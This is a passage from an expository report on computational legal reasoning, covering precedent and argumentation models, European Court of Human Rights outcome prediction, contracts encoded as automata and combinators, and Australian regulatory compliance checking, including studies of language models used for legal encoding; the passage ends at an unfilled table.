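The American philosopher John Horty gave an exact account of how far earlier decisions limit a later court, in a 2011 article and in joint work with Bench-Capon the following year. Suppose a court decides for one side because of a set of factors U, all of which favour that side. Let V be the set of all factors present that favoured the loser. The decision establishes that U outranks V, and therefore that any larger set containing U outranks V and any smaller set within V. A later court may decide for either side, as long as its decision creates no ranking that contradicts an existing one.

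If we treat *Keeble* and *Young* as decisions of one legal system, the account gives definite answers:

```
Keeble, decided on livelihood alone:
    {livelihood} > {no possession}

Young, decided on lack of possession alone:
    {no possession} > {livelihood}                       contradicts Keeble

Young, decided on lack of possession and competition:
    {no possession, competitor's livelihood} > {livelihood}    consistent
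```

The court in *Young* could therefore find for Hitchens only by giving a reason that includes the competition between the two men. This matches what lawyers call distinguishing a precedent, which means following a rule while adding an exception for a new fact.

The answer in *Young* depends on reading *Keeble* as a decision about livelihood, but the judges in *Pierson* read it as a decision about land. On their reading, *Keeble* establishes only that land, or land and livelihood together, outranks lack of possession, and the court in *Young* was free to decide either way. A person still has to say what the reason for a decision was. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, add that irrelevant distinctions may unduly affect the result in formal accounts such as Horty's. For example, a court could avoid following a precedent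 by pointing to a new factor that bears on an issue nobody disputes.

### Computing which arguments stand

Factors describe cases, but the judges in *Pierson* argued mostly about what possession requires. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a very general way to evaluate arguments. His argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. Dung used only the pattern of attacks to evaluate the arguments and ignored their content.

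The cautious way to decide which arguments stand is to compute the grounded extension. The procedure first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension.

Five arguments from Bench-Capon's version of *Pierson* are enough to show the method:

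- A: Post had a right to the fox he was pursuing.
- B: Post did not possess the fox.
- E: Post had made an effort that promised success.
- M: Mere pursuit is not enough; the hunter must bring the animal within certain control. (Judge Tompkins, for the majority)
- O: A reasonable prospect of capture is enough. (Judge Livingston, dissenting)

```
A  <---  B  <---  E  <---  M  <-->  O
```

Without Livingston's argument O, nothing attacks M, so we accept M. M attacks E, so we reject E. Only E attacks B, so we accept B. B attacks A, so we reject A. The grounded extension is {M, B}, and Post loses.

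Once we add O, every argument has an attacker, so the procedure has nowhere to start and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defined preferred extensions. These are sets whose members do not attack one another, that counterattack every attacker, and that cannot be enlarged without losing these properties. The two here are {M, B}, the majority's position, and {O, E, A}, the dissent's. Bench-Capon's full framework for the animal cases, with 26 arguments and 33 attacks, splits in the same way for *Pierson*.

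Ranking the values behind the arguments breaks the tie. Tompkins wanted a clear and certain test, and Livingston wanted to encourage people to kill foxes. If certainty matters more, the attack of O on M fails and the calculation ends at {M, B}. If killing foxes matters more, it ends at {O, E, A}. The diagram shows exactly where the disagreement lies, but it gives a judge no basis for choosing between the two values.

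Dung's method also does not settle which arguments attack which. In an example from Bench-Capon, one person argues that Kerry can fly because Kerry is a bird, and another replies that Kerry cannot fly because Kerry is a kiwi. The two conclusions contradict each other, but Bench-Capon records only the reply's attack on the first argument, because that is how people naturally understand the exchange. He made similar judgements when he modelled the animal cases.

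### Building arguments from rules

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor worked out in the 1990s how to construct such arguments from legal rules. In their system, the parties can also argue about priorities, for example over whether a later rule beats an earlier one. ASPIC+, a general framework that Prakken and others developed afterwards, distinguishes strict rules, whose conclusions always follow, from defeasible ones. The two opinions in *Pierson* might look like this:

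```
r1 (defeasible)  x was first to pursue the animal with a reasonable
                 prospect of capture  =>  x is its sole owner
r2 (defeasible)  x was first to bring the animal within certain
                 control              =>  x is its sole owner
s1 (strict)      x is its sole owner  ->  nobody else is its sole owner
```

Post uses r1 to conclude that he is the sole owner. Pierson uses r2 to conclude that he is the sole owner instead, and then s1 to conclude that Post is not. The two arguments attack each other. If r2 has priority over r1, only Pierson's attack succeeds. The program passes the successful attacks to Dung's method.

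An ASPIC+ argument can also attack a premise, or the step from a reason to a conclusion. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues illustrate the second kind of attack with a buyer called John. John's purchase of something is a reason to conclude that he owns it. If he did not buy it in good faith, he still bought it, but the purchase does not support that conclusion. Prakken, Wyner and colleagues treat CATO's moves in the same way in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, representing citations as defeasible inferences that further arguments can undercut.

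These methods deal with open texture better than the nationality program did. A model of *Pierson* can set out reasons for and against calling Post's chase possession, with the decisions that support each. People still have to decide which factors are present and how much weight each one gets. A model in which either the plaintiff or the defendant must win also cannot express the equal split in the baseball case, unless someone breaks the dispute into smaller questions. Bench-Capon's *Representing Popov v Hayashi with Dimensions and Factors* applies several of the methods to that case.

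### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

Bench-Capon, in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, claims that systems built on legal knowledge often predict more than 90% of decisions correctly, compared with about 80% for machine learning. They also need far fewer cases. HYPO used fewer than 30 and CATO used 148. He advocates this approach, and its best-documented test comes from his own group in Liverpool.

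The group's method, ANGELIC, arranges the law on a subject as a tree, with the verdict at the top, then issues, then factors, then questions that a user answers from the facts. The conditions for accepting or rejecting each node refer only to the nodes directly beneath it, so a change in the law often means editing a single node. The Liverpool researchers applied ANGELIC to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2020), in *An explainable approach to deducing outcomes*, tested the first version, which had 51 nodes, on ten cases chosen to exercise different parts of the program. The program matched the actual outcome in all ten.

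For the 2023 study, Collenette and colleagues added 30 cases, half of them violations. The program got 39 of the 40 cases right, which they report as 97%. They compare this with 84% for a machine-learning system on 80 Article 6 cases. But that system worked from the text of the cases, whereas the Liverpool researchers read each case and entered its factors by hand. A judgment that finds a violation usually states what the authorities did wrong, so identifying its factors is already most of the task of classifying the case. Where a judgment didn't mention something, such as whether the accused understood the language of the charge, the researchers assumed there had been no problem.

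Collenette and colleagues make a similar criticism of the machine-learning systems, which also learn from texts that the court wrote after deciding. One such system, JURI Says, later predicted the outcomes of new cases as they arose, and by July 2022 it had been right only 59% of the time. No comparable test on undecided cases exists for the 97% figure.

The single error, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, came from one factor that the researchers had wrongly marked as present. The method let them trace the error to its source, which is an advantage, but the error also shows that the method's accuracy depends on people marking the factors correctly.

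### Machines that find the factors

Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step. They first had 27 final-year law students label Article 6 cases with the issues and factors of a revised tree. The students' agreement was 0.55 for violations and 0.57 for other cases, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. They were reading the court's own legal reasoning, so identifying factors takes a fair amount of judgement even under good conditions.

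The researchers then trained older, BERT-based language models to find the same labels from the facts alone. They scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the factors that are present and adds few that are not. The average score out of 100 was 55 for the five broad issues and 38 for the 34 most detailed factors, while random guessing would have scored 33 and 15. The models got 88% of the detailed labels right, but always answering "absent" would have got about 90% right.

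Newer models are much better at reading, and researchers have tested them both on finding factors and on reasoning with them. In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues supplied the factors and tested only the reasoning. They generated 253 pairs of invented trade secrets cases for each task, with four factors per case, and gave the models CATO's hierarchy. Every model found all the distinctions between the two cases every time. When asked whether a given distinction could be emphasised or downplayed, the reasoning models were right between 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92% (GPT-5) of the time. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 34% when they had to list every significant distinction, meaning one that a party can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay, although a single wrong item made the whole answer count as wrong. These models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may well do better. But a conventional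 program produced the correct answers by applying the definitions, so someone who already has the factors has little reason to use a language model for this step.

The most encouraging figure on finding factors comes from Zhang and Ashley's 2026 study. They had one language model write passages of two to four sentences, each expressing a particular CATO factor, and had other models check the labels. Human checks confirmed the models' labels for 217 of 220 passages. They also showed that simple classifiers could detect each factor almost perfectly from the internal activity of three small language models. However, a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the passages may have been easy to recognise by their vocabulary.

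Real cases are probably harder. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found that experts disagreed with automatic techniques' choice of passages to explain predictions about the European Court of Human Rights. The parties in a real dispute may also disagree about whether a factor is present. In *Technicon Data Systems v. Curtis 1000*, a Delaware case of 1984, the question was whether outsiders could readily work out the plaintiff's secret. The court held that they could not, noting that the attempt had taken more than two thousand hours without yielding a fully working product.

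## A loan agreement written as a program

The hunters in the wild-animal cases had no agreement about who would own the fox, but the parties to a contract can settle such questions in advance, and lenders usually try to. In *Contract as Automaton*, Flood and Goodenough (2015) wrote out a short loan agreement and represented it as a finite automaton, one of the simplest mathematical models of a computer. They argue that a well-drafted financial contract already has this structure, even if its drafter didn't think of it that way.

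In the agreement, a bank lends a company $1,000 in June 2014 at 5% simple interest. The company owes $550 on 1 June 2015 and $525 on 1 June 2016. It also promises that its assets will exceed its liabilities and that it will pay its taxes on time. If it misses a payment, breaks a promise or files for bankruptcy, the bank can give notice, and the company then has two days to fix, or "cure", the default. If it doesn't, everything it still owes falls due at once, which lawyers call acceleration.

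### Twenty-seven states

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a finite set of events, a start state, a set of end states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for every combination of state and event. Flood and Goodenough's loan has 27 states and 20 events. If all goes well, seven events occur: the parties sign, the company asks for the money, the bank pays it out, the first due date arrives, the company pays $550, the second due date arrives, and the company pays $525. This route passes through eight states. Another 16 cover default by the company, and the last three cover litigation, cancellation and default by the bank.

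A Python version of the first instalment, with most of the labels simplified, looks like this:

```python
rules = {
    ("payment 1 accruing", "due date arrives"): "payment 1 due",
    ("payment 1 due", "pays $550"): "payment 2 accruing",
    ("payment 1 due", "a day passes"): "payment missed",
    ("payment missed", "notice"): "notified of missed payment",
    ("notified of missed payment", "pays $550"): "payment 2 accruing",
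    ("notified of missed payment", "two days pass"): "$1,075 due now",
    ("payment 1 accruing", "tax unpaid"): "promise broken",
    ("promise broken", "notice"): "notified of broken promise",
    ("notified of broken promise", "cured"): "payment 1 accruing",
    ("notified of broken promise", "two days pass"): "$1,075 due now",
}

def run(state, events):
    for event in events:
        state = rules.get((state, event), state)
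    return state

print(run("payment 1 accruing",
          ["due date arrives", "a day passes", "pays $550",
           "notice", "two days pass"]))
```

An event with no entry leaves the state unchanged, as in the original. Anyone can answer some questions from the list. For example, a company that misses the first payment and does nothing for two days after notice owes $1,075, the sum of both instalments. In the full table, if the bank never pays out the loan, the company can only sue, agree to cancel, or wait until the six-year time limit for lawsuits expires.

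The list also shows mistakes. The program above prints "$1,075 due now", although the company paid its $550 only one day late and before the bank gave notice. Flood and Goodenough's full table gives the same result, because a payment has no effect in the state "payment missed". Under the agreement, a default counts only if it remains uncured two days after notice, so a court would presumably accept the late payment as a cure. Flood and Goodenough defined an event for curing a missed payment, but no transition uses it.

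The table has a second gap. Suppose the bank gives notice of an unpaid tax bill on 31 May 2015 and the company pays the bill on 2 June. The first payment's due date, 1 June, arrives while the loan is in the state "notified of broken promise", which has no entry for that event. Paying the bill returns the loan to "payment 1 accruing", but the due date has already passed, so the first payment never falls due. These gaps are errors in the encoding rather than in the loan. A program could find them by searching all 540 combinations of state and event, which nobody can do with the English text.

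An automaton has no memory beyond its current state, so the table needs a separate set of default states for each instalment, ten states in all. A mortgage with 360 monthly payments would need about 3,600. Flood and Goodenough accept that an automaton would be a cumbersome way to run a loan and offer it as a diagram of the contract's logic. They also use it to measure the contract's complexity, by writing all the sequences of events that complete the contract as a single string of 109 symbols, 82 of which come from defaults.

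### A bond and an option

Flood and Goodenough note that contract pricing models tend to ignore default and follow only the expected path. The best-known formal language for pricing contracts comes from *Composing contracts* (Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward, 2000). It builds contracts from a small set of operators, or combinators, each of which makes a contract or turns simpler contracts into a larger one. The table uses the simplified operators from Peyton Jones and Eber's later version of the paper, *How to write a financial contract*.

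| Operator | What the holder gets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `zero` | Nothing | 0 |
| `one GBP` | £1 immediately | £1 |
| `scale (konst x) c` | Contract c with every payment multiplied by x | x times the value of c |
| `give c` | Contract c with rights and obligations swapped | Minus the value of c |
| ``c `and` d`` | Both contracts | The sum of the values |
| ``c `or` d`` | A choice of one, made immediately | The larger value |
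| `when (at t) c` | Contract c at date t | The expected value of c at t, discounted to today |

A zero-coupon bond pays a fixed sum on a fixed date, with no interest before then. A European option gives its holder the right, but no duty, to acquire some other contract on one particular date. Each takes one line:

```haskell
zcb t x k    = when (at t) (scale (konst x) (one k))
european t u = when (at t) (u `or` zero)
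```

Here `k` is a currency and `u` is the contract that the option holder may acquire. An option to buy, one year from now (`t1`), a bond that pays £100 a year after that (`t2`), for a price of £95, is then:

```haskell
european t1 (zcb t2 100 GBP `and` give (scale (konst 95) (one GBP)))
```

We can calculate the price by following the structure of this expression. Suppose that interest is 5% this year and will be either 3% or 7% next year, with equal probability. In a year the bond will be worth £97.09 or £93.46, so buying it for £95 will be worth £2.09 or minus £1.54. The `or` takes the larger of this and zero, which gives £2.09 or nothing. The `when` averages the two to £1.04 and discounts the result at 5%, so the option is worth about 99 pence today. The text determines only which calculations to do, so someone who expects other interest rates will get a different price.

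Peyton Jones and Eber quote a financial engineer who called the lack of a precise way to describe complex contracts "the bane of our lives". The combinators provide one, and new contracts need no new pricing program. But none of the combinators represents a late payment, a notice or a cure. They can price a loan on which everyone pays, but they can't record a default, as the automaton can.

### What later languages treat as basic

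Symboleo, from the University of Ottawa, represents contracts using obligations, which are duties one party owes another, and powers, which let a party change the contract, for example by suspending or ending it. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (Meloche, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an energy contract in which a household sells electricity to a buyer. Late payment gives the household the power to suspend its own obligations, and the wrong voltage gives the buyer the power to terminate. The tool turns specifications of about 41 lines into roughly 618 lines of JavaScript that monitor whether the parties perform. Meloche and colleagues take this as a sign of saved effort, although they did not time any programmers.

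*Pacta sunt servanda* (Crafa, Laneve and Sartor, 2021) introduced Stipula, a programming language that has a special construct for the moment of agreement and treats money and other assets differently from ordinary data. A program can move an asset but not copy it, so nobody can spend the same money twice. In the paper's bicycle-rental contract, the borrower's payment goes into a wallet that the program controls, the borrower receives a code for using the bicycle, and the program pays the lender when the rental ends. Stipula represents obligations as checks at a deadline. The Stipula loan in *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts* (2025) has three instalments and moves to a "fail" state if the client does not pay one within 30 days, whereas the bank in Flood and Goodenough's agreement would have had to give notice first.

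L4, which grew out of research at Singapore Management University, is built around rules: who must do what by when, what follows if they do and what follows if they don't. Definitions can have exceptions. The L4 documentation's *Contract As Automaton Example* teaches the language with Flood and Goodenough's loan. Simplified, the first payment might read:

```
PARTY  borrower
MUST   pay 550
WITHIN the day it falls due
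HENCE  the second payment accrues
LEST   the lender may give notice
```

The "lest" branch states what happens after a breach, which the simple deontic logic of the 1950s could not express without paradox. The SWI-Prolog website also has an adaptation of the loan agreement as a logic program, signed "RAK", presumably Robert Kowalski. Its rules have the form "event initiates new state if current state", which is similar to the automaton's rules.

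The Common Domain Model has the most commercial weight. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that publishes the standard contract for derivatives, released the first version in 2018 and now develops it as open-source software with two other trade associations. Its basic units are trades and the events that change them, such as the start of a trade, a rate reset, a payment or the transfer of a party's position to someone else. It is designed so that both sides of a trade record each event in the same way, whereas the other languages leave the recording to whoever runs the contract. ISDA also uses the model to write reporting regulations as code, and the French bank BNP Paribas used that code when revised American reporting rules took effect in December 2022.

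Combinators have commercial users too. Eber founded LexiFi, which sells software for describing and pricing complex financial products. Digital Asset, an American company, has a library called Contingent Claims based on the same two papers, according to a developers' forum thread titled *Could you share the paper "How to write a financial contract"?* Symboleo and Stipula were still university projects in 2025.

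### Proving that clauses conflict

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts*, used one to check agreements for the sale of companies. In their invented example, Eva sells a pretzel bakery to Chris for €40,000, and the deal closes on day 28. A later clause transfers the bakery to a bank as security for a debt. Their encoding has no operator for "ought". Each duty has a date on which someone performs it, and −1 means that nobody does:

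```
transfer clause:   d = -1  or  (d >= 28 and owner(bakery) = Eva)
security clause:   owner(bakery) = Bank
question:          can d be 0 or more?
```

The solver finds that it cannot, because the bakery has only one owner, and reports the two clauses that conflict. A second check shows that the parties can carry out the contract, but only because Chris may withdraw when Eva fails to deliver.

The solver also found a conflict between deadlines. Eva warrants that the bakery can make 10,000 pretzels a day. If it can't, she has 28 days from Chris's complaint to fix the problem and another 14 to pay compensation, but claims expire on day 70. If Chris complains on day 29, the compensation isn't due until day 71.

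For a more realistic test, Khoja and colleagues took a German template of about 11,300 words, in German and English combined, and planted five errors in it. One error set the minimum compensation at €20,000 but capped all compensation at 1% of the €1.8 million price, or €18,000, so the seller could never owe anything. The program found all five errors, and no check took longer than 30 milliseconds. The researchers chose the errors and also wrote the checks, so the test doesn't show how many mistakes the program would find in a contract drafted by someone else. They do not claim that it finds every inconsistency.

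They also translated the clauses by hand, and their encoding of the bakery example contains a mistake. The contract sets compensation at €100 for every 100 missing pretzels, but the formula in the encoding sets it at €1,000. For 2,000 missing pretzels, Eva owes €2,000 under the contract and €20,000 under the encoding. Khoja and colleagues thought such mismatches rather unlikely because the lawyers on the team had carefully reviewed the formalizations. No solver could have caught this mistake, since both amounts are consistent with the other clauses.

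### Judgement, courts and The DAO

Flood and Goodenough's automaton has a yes-or-no event for whether the company's liabilities exceed its assets. Accountants may need many assumptions to decide that, and Flood and Goodenough acknowledge that their method moves much of a contract's ambiguity from the transitions into the definitions of events. For example, merger agreements usually let the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse change". A programmer can add this as one more event, but in *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) the Delaware Court of Chancery needed a trial and a very long opinion to decide that one had occurred. A duty to use "reasonable efforts" is similar, because a court has to compare a party's conduct over months with what others would have done.

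Courts can also change what follows from an event. Crafa and colleagues note that the law may deny effect to a clause, such as one that sets an excessive interest rate, and may add rights the parties never mentioned, such as a consumer's right to withdraw from an online purchase. In the loan, a bankruptcy filing, followed by notice, leads to a state in which the company must immediately pay everything it owes. But in the United States, a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most attempts to collect a debt. Flood and Goodenough allow for courts by adding a lawsuit as an event in every state. A lawsuit always leads to the same end state, where the court's decision replaces the automaton.

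The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, the network's currency. Members who left could withdraw their share, but the program sent the money before it reduced the member's balance. In June an attacker used a second program that asked for the money again each time a payment arrived, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in English, so one could argue that the attacker had only used the contract as written. Most Ethereum users disagreed and adopted a new version of the ledger that moved the money back. A minority kept the old one, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

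### Why finance came first

Financial contracts are repetitive. Khoja and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text in international company acquisitions changes little or not at all from one deal to the next, so a library of encoded clauses can serve many contracts. Company sales are also easier to encode because their drafters exclude references to statutes as far as possible, which leaves the contract's meaning almost entirely in its own text. The nationality program, by contrast, had to rely on its user to determine whether someone had the right of abode under another Act.

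The inputs are also easier to agree on. Peyton Jones and Eber allow a contract to depend only on "observables", quantities whose value both parties will accept at any time, such as an interest rate or the temperature in Los Angeles. They exclude subjective values, such as what a house insurance policy is worth to its owner. Where an event does need judgement, the industry has sometimes appointed someone to decide it. For credit derivatives, which pay out when a borrower gets into trouble, ISDA committees rule on whether a "failure to pay" or a "repudiation" has occurred, and everyone who holds such a contract can then treat the answer as a yes or no.

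Above all, the parties to a loan agreement choose its rules and can change them. If a clause is too vague to encode, a bank can ask its counterparty to accept a number instead, whereas an official who has to encode "good character" can't renegotiate it with the applicant. Flood and Goodenough expect that encoding standard agreements could also suggest ways to redraft them.

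## Checking compliance with an Australian telecommunications code

Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code sets out how phone and internet companies must treat their customers, including when customers complain. A new version took effect on 1 September 2012, and from April 2013 companies had to attest every year that they complied. In May and June 2012, Guido Governatori's group at NICTA, an Australian research centre, worked with one company to find out whether software could check compliance in advance. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) describes the trial.

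The group translated the section on complaint handling by hand into 176 rules, 33 of which only define terms. The rules are built from 223 basic statements such as "the customer consents". The section has about 100 clauses and relies on about 120 terms that the Code defines elsewhere. Unlike the British Nationality Act, it mostly imposes duties. The group counted 90 different duties to bring something about and 11 to keep something as it is.

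### When a company may close a complaint

Clause 8.2.1(a)(xiv) lets a company close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e). The group wrote its rules in defeasible deontic logic, which combines rules that have exceptions with operators for duty and permission. In a simplified version of its notation, the clause might read:

```
r1:  complaint(x)                             =>  [O] not close(x)
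r2:  complaint(x), customer_consents(x)       =>  [P] close(x)
r3:  complaint(x), complied_with_8.2.1c(x)    =>  [P] close(x)

priorities:  r2 > r1,  r3 > r1
```

Here [O] marks an obligation and [P] a permission. The double arrow marks a defeasible rule, as in ASPIC+, and a single arrow marks a strict one, such as "urgent_complaint(x) -> complaint(x)". Two more rules like r3 would cover (d) and (e).

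To establish a conclusion, the program needs a rule for it whose conditions hold. It must also show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either has conditions that fail or is beaten by a stronger rule. Suppose Ann complains about a bill and has not agreed to anything. Only r1 applies, so the company must not close her complaint. If she then consents, r2 applies as well and beats r1, so the company may close it. Without the priority of r2 over r1, the two rules would block each other and the program would draw neither conclusion. The full encoding contains seven priorities.

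The logic also has a way to link a duty to a second duty that repairs its breach. Governatori's example is a restaurant:

```
restaurant, [P] sell_alcohol  =>  [O] show_licence  ⊗  [O] pay_fine
```

A restaurant licensed to sell alcohol must display its licence, and if it doesn't, it must pay a fine. The chain of duties can continue if it doesn't pay.

The person writing the formal rules has to decide whether a text contains such a chain. Another clause of the Code requires companies to resolve complaints fairly and efficiently "and" to escalate them internally if the customer asks. Governatori cites it as an example of a repair, with escalation as the less ideal outcome. But one could also read the clause as imposing two separate duties, in which case escalating a complaint would not repair a failure to handle it fairly.

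### Chisholm's puzzle

Standard deontic logic, the simple system described at the start of this report, cannot handle duties that arise from a breach. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences about a man called Jones. Let g be "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t be "Jones tells them he is coming".

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours. | O g |
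| 2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O (g → t) |
| 3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | not-g → O not-t |
| 4. He does not go. | not-g |

The sentences are perfectly consistent in English, but McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, an overview of deontic logic, show how the formulas produce a contradiction:

1. In the standard logic, if "g → t" ought to be so and g ought to be so, then t ought to be so. Sentences 1 and 2 therefore give O t, and Jones ought to tell them.
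2. Sentences 3 and 4 give O not-t, so he ought not to tell them.
3. The standard logic does not allow conflicting duties, so these two results contradict each other.

Rewriting the formulas doesn't help, because each rewrite makes one sentence redundant, although in English every sentence adds something. If sentence 2 becomes "g → O t", it follows from sentence 4, because classical logic counts any conditional with a false "if" part as true. If sentence 3 becomes "O (not-g → not-t)", it follows from sentence 1.

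Logicians have proposed remedies for more than fifty years, and *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) offers a recent one. Some rely on time, so that Jones's duty to tell his neighbours he is coming lasts until he can no longer go. McNamara and Prakken object that this does not fit Chisholm's story, because Jones may decide to stay home while he could still go, and even then he should not tell them he is coming.

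The chain of repairs comes from Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, who merged sentences 1 and 3 into a single rule. In the notation used above:

```
r1:          =>  [O] help  ⊗  [O] not tell
r2:  help    =>  [O] tell

fact:  not help
```

The first rule has no conditions, so Jones has a duty to help. The fact shows that he has breached it. The next duty in the chain therefore applies, and he must not tell them he is coming. Only r2 supports the opposite conclusion, and it applies only if he helps. The program derives one duty about telling instead of two, and still records that Jones breached his duty to help.

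| What Jones does | Result |
|---|---|
| Helps and tells them | No breach |
| Helps without telling them | Breach without repair |
| Stays at home and does not tell them | Breach with repair |
| Stays at home after telling them he is coming | Breach without repair |

The third row is a repair only in a loose sense, because Jones's silence doesn't help neighbours who needed him. Similar doubts arise in law, where paying a fine doesn't usually make the original conduct lawful. Governatori therefore distinguishes strong compliance, in which nobody breaches a duty, from weak compliance, in which someone does but repairs every breach. A company and its regulator could easily disagree about which of the two the law requires.

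### Following a complaint through the company

The group's program, Regorous, compares such rules with a diagram of a company's procedure. Someone first labels each step with its effects, meaning the statements that become true when an employee completes it. The program then lists the possible paths through the diagram and follows each one. At every step it updates what is true, applies the rules to find which duties have come into force, and adds them to those still open from earlier steps. It marks each duty as met, breached or pending, and checks whether a later duty in the chain has repaired any breach.

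How it marks a duty depends on the kind of duty. The Code contains clear examples of three:

- If a customer complains by telephone, the company must acknowledge the complaint immediately, so the duty applies at a single step.
- If the complaint arrives by e-mail, the company has two working days. It only has to acknowledge the complaint once, at any step before the deadline.
- While a complaint about a disputed amount is unresolved, the company must not take credit management action over that amount, such as chasing the debt. This duty must hold at every step until the dispute ends, and a single lapse is a breach.

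Suppose a company sends difficult e-mailed complaints to a technician, who needs three working days, and acknowledges the complaints only after that. The program would follow this path as shown below.

| Step | Acknowledge within two working days | Do not close without consent |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail arrives | Pending | Kept |
| Technician investigates for three days | Breached, still in force | Kept |
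| Company acknowledges the complaint | Met late | Kept |
| Company closes the complaint without asking | No longer in force | Breached |

The duty to acknowledge a complaint survives the missed deadline because the Code requires acknowledgement in any case, and the deadline is an additional requirement. For other duties, the person encoding the rule may have to specify that a breach ends them. If the company answers simple complaints on the same day and closes them only with consent, its procedure complies on one path but not on the other. Governatori calls this partial compliance, and calls a procedure fully compliant only if every path complies.

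The company in the trial had no diagrams of its procedures, so the researchers drew them with employees who knew the Code. Regorous found several areas where the existing procedures would not comply with the new version. The company already knew about some of them, but others were new to its analysts and were real problems. The team corrected the procedures and designed a few new ones that the Code required, for a total of six diagrams. Checking the largest, which had 41 steps and 12 decision points, took about 40 seconds on a laptop, and the others took only seconds.

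This is the developer's own account. It gives no count of the problems, and no independent audit tested whether the program missed any. The result also depends on how the steps are labelled. The Code requires companies to demonstrate fairness and courtesy, and a program can check this only if somebody has already labelled a step as fair. A diagram also can't show whether employees follow the procedure. Governatori suggests running the same check on a company's computer logs, which would show what happened to each complaint if employees recorded it.

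### Why checking can take so long

A diagram with eleven two-way decisions and one three-way decision, like the largest in the trial, has up to 6,144 paths if the decisions come one after another. Each further two-way decision doubles the number, so thirty two-way decisions in a row produce more than a billion paths. A clever program might avoid following every path, but Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, give strong reasons to think that no method is fast in every case.

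Their proof starts from the problem of determining whether a logical formula, such as "a or b or not-a", is true whether each letter is true or false. For any such formula, we can build a procedure with one decision for each letter, where one branch makes the letter true and the other makes it false. We then impose a single duty to keep the formula true at every step. The procedure fully complies exactly when the formula is true for every combination of letters. A fast general method for checking compliance would therefore also test formulas quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method for testing formulas exists. In technical terms, checking compliance is coNP-complete. We can quickly confirm that a given path breaks a duty, but proving that no such path exists can take exponentially longer as the procedure grows.

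The proof depends on a duty that contains a whole formula. The problem is much easier if a duty, its trigger and its deadline are each a single statement, such as "the company has acknowledged the complaint". For duties of this kind, *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) describes a method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, however many duties there are. The procedure must have no loops, and its branches must nest inside one another. The method searches small parts of the procedure for ways to break a duty, then combines the results for larger and larger parts.

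Finding out whether a procedure has even one compliant path can be harder than checking whether every path complies. A program can check full compliance one duty at a time, because a procedure falls short if any path breaks any duty. A single compliant path has to satisfy all the duties together, and with several duties, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even when each duty is a single statement. These results concern the worst case, and the 40 seconds in the trial suggest that an ordinary complaints procedure may be much easier to check.

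### Building codes and bank reports

Singapore's building authorities began to check digital building plans automatically in the early 2000s. Software can compare the width of a door or the height of a step with a minimum if the architect's file identifies the object as a door or a step. Other building rules set a goal without a number, such as England's requirement that a building have "appropriate means of escape in case of fire". A programmer can turn "appropriate" into a label, as Governatori's group did with fairness, but a fire engineer still has to check whether the label applies.

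In 2018 and 2019, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England worked with several banks on the Digital Regulatory Reporting pilots, which turned selected reporting rules into code. Reporting rules consist largely of definitions and calculations, so vague words were less of an obstacle than the data. Banks store similar facts under different names and definitions, and one piece of code can't run on all their records until they agree on a common description. Because both efforts concentrated on selected rules, they are poor evidence of what share of a whole rulebook could be encoded. The Australian group translated a whole section, but replacing every vague term with a label doesn't necessarily make a section checkable by machine.

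### Language models as translators

Writing the rules is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite anecdotal reports that an experienced person can encode only four or five pages a day. They divided clauses 8.2.1(a) to (c) of the Code into 22 short passages and had language models translate them. The researchers, who included Governatori, had an earlier expert encoding to compare with the results.

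The study used eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The best prompt had the model define the basic statements, work out the if-then structure, identify the duties, permissions and prohibitions, and then write the rules. It included three worked examples from other parts of the complaints section. The researchers also tried submitting all the passages at once, training GPT-4o further on 44 other passages, and having one model choose the basic statements for another to use.

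Six questions determined the marks. The first was whether the rules covered everything in the passage. The other five concerned, in order, each rule's syntax, meaning, type of duty or permission, conditions and choice of names, and a rule that failed one of these automatically failed the later ones. For example, if a model writes two rules for a passage, one perfect and one with the wrong conditions, they score 5 out of 5 and 3 out of 5, an average of 0.8. If the rules don't cover the whole passage, that score is halved to 0.4.

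The comparison with the 52-rule expert encoding was simpler. It counted the rules whose conditions and conclusion both meant the same as those in an expert's rule.

| Setup | Rules written | Full matches | Share of expert rules matched |
|---|---|---|---|
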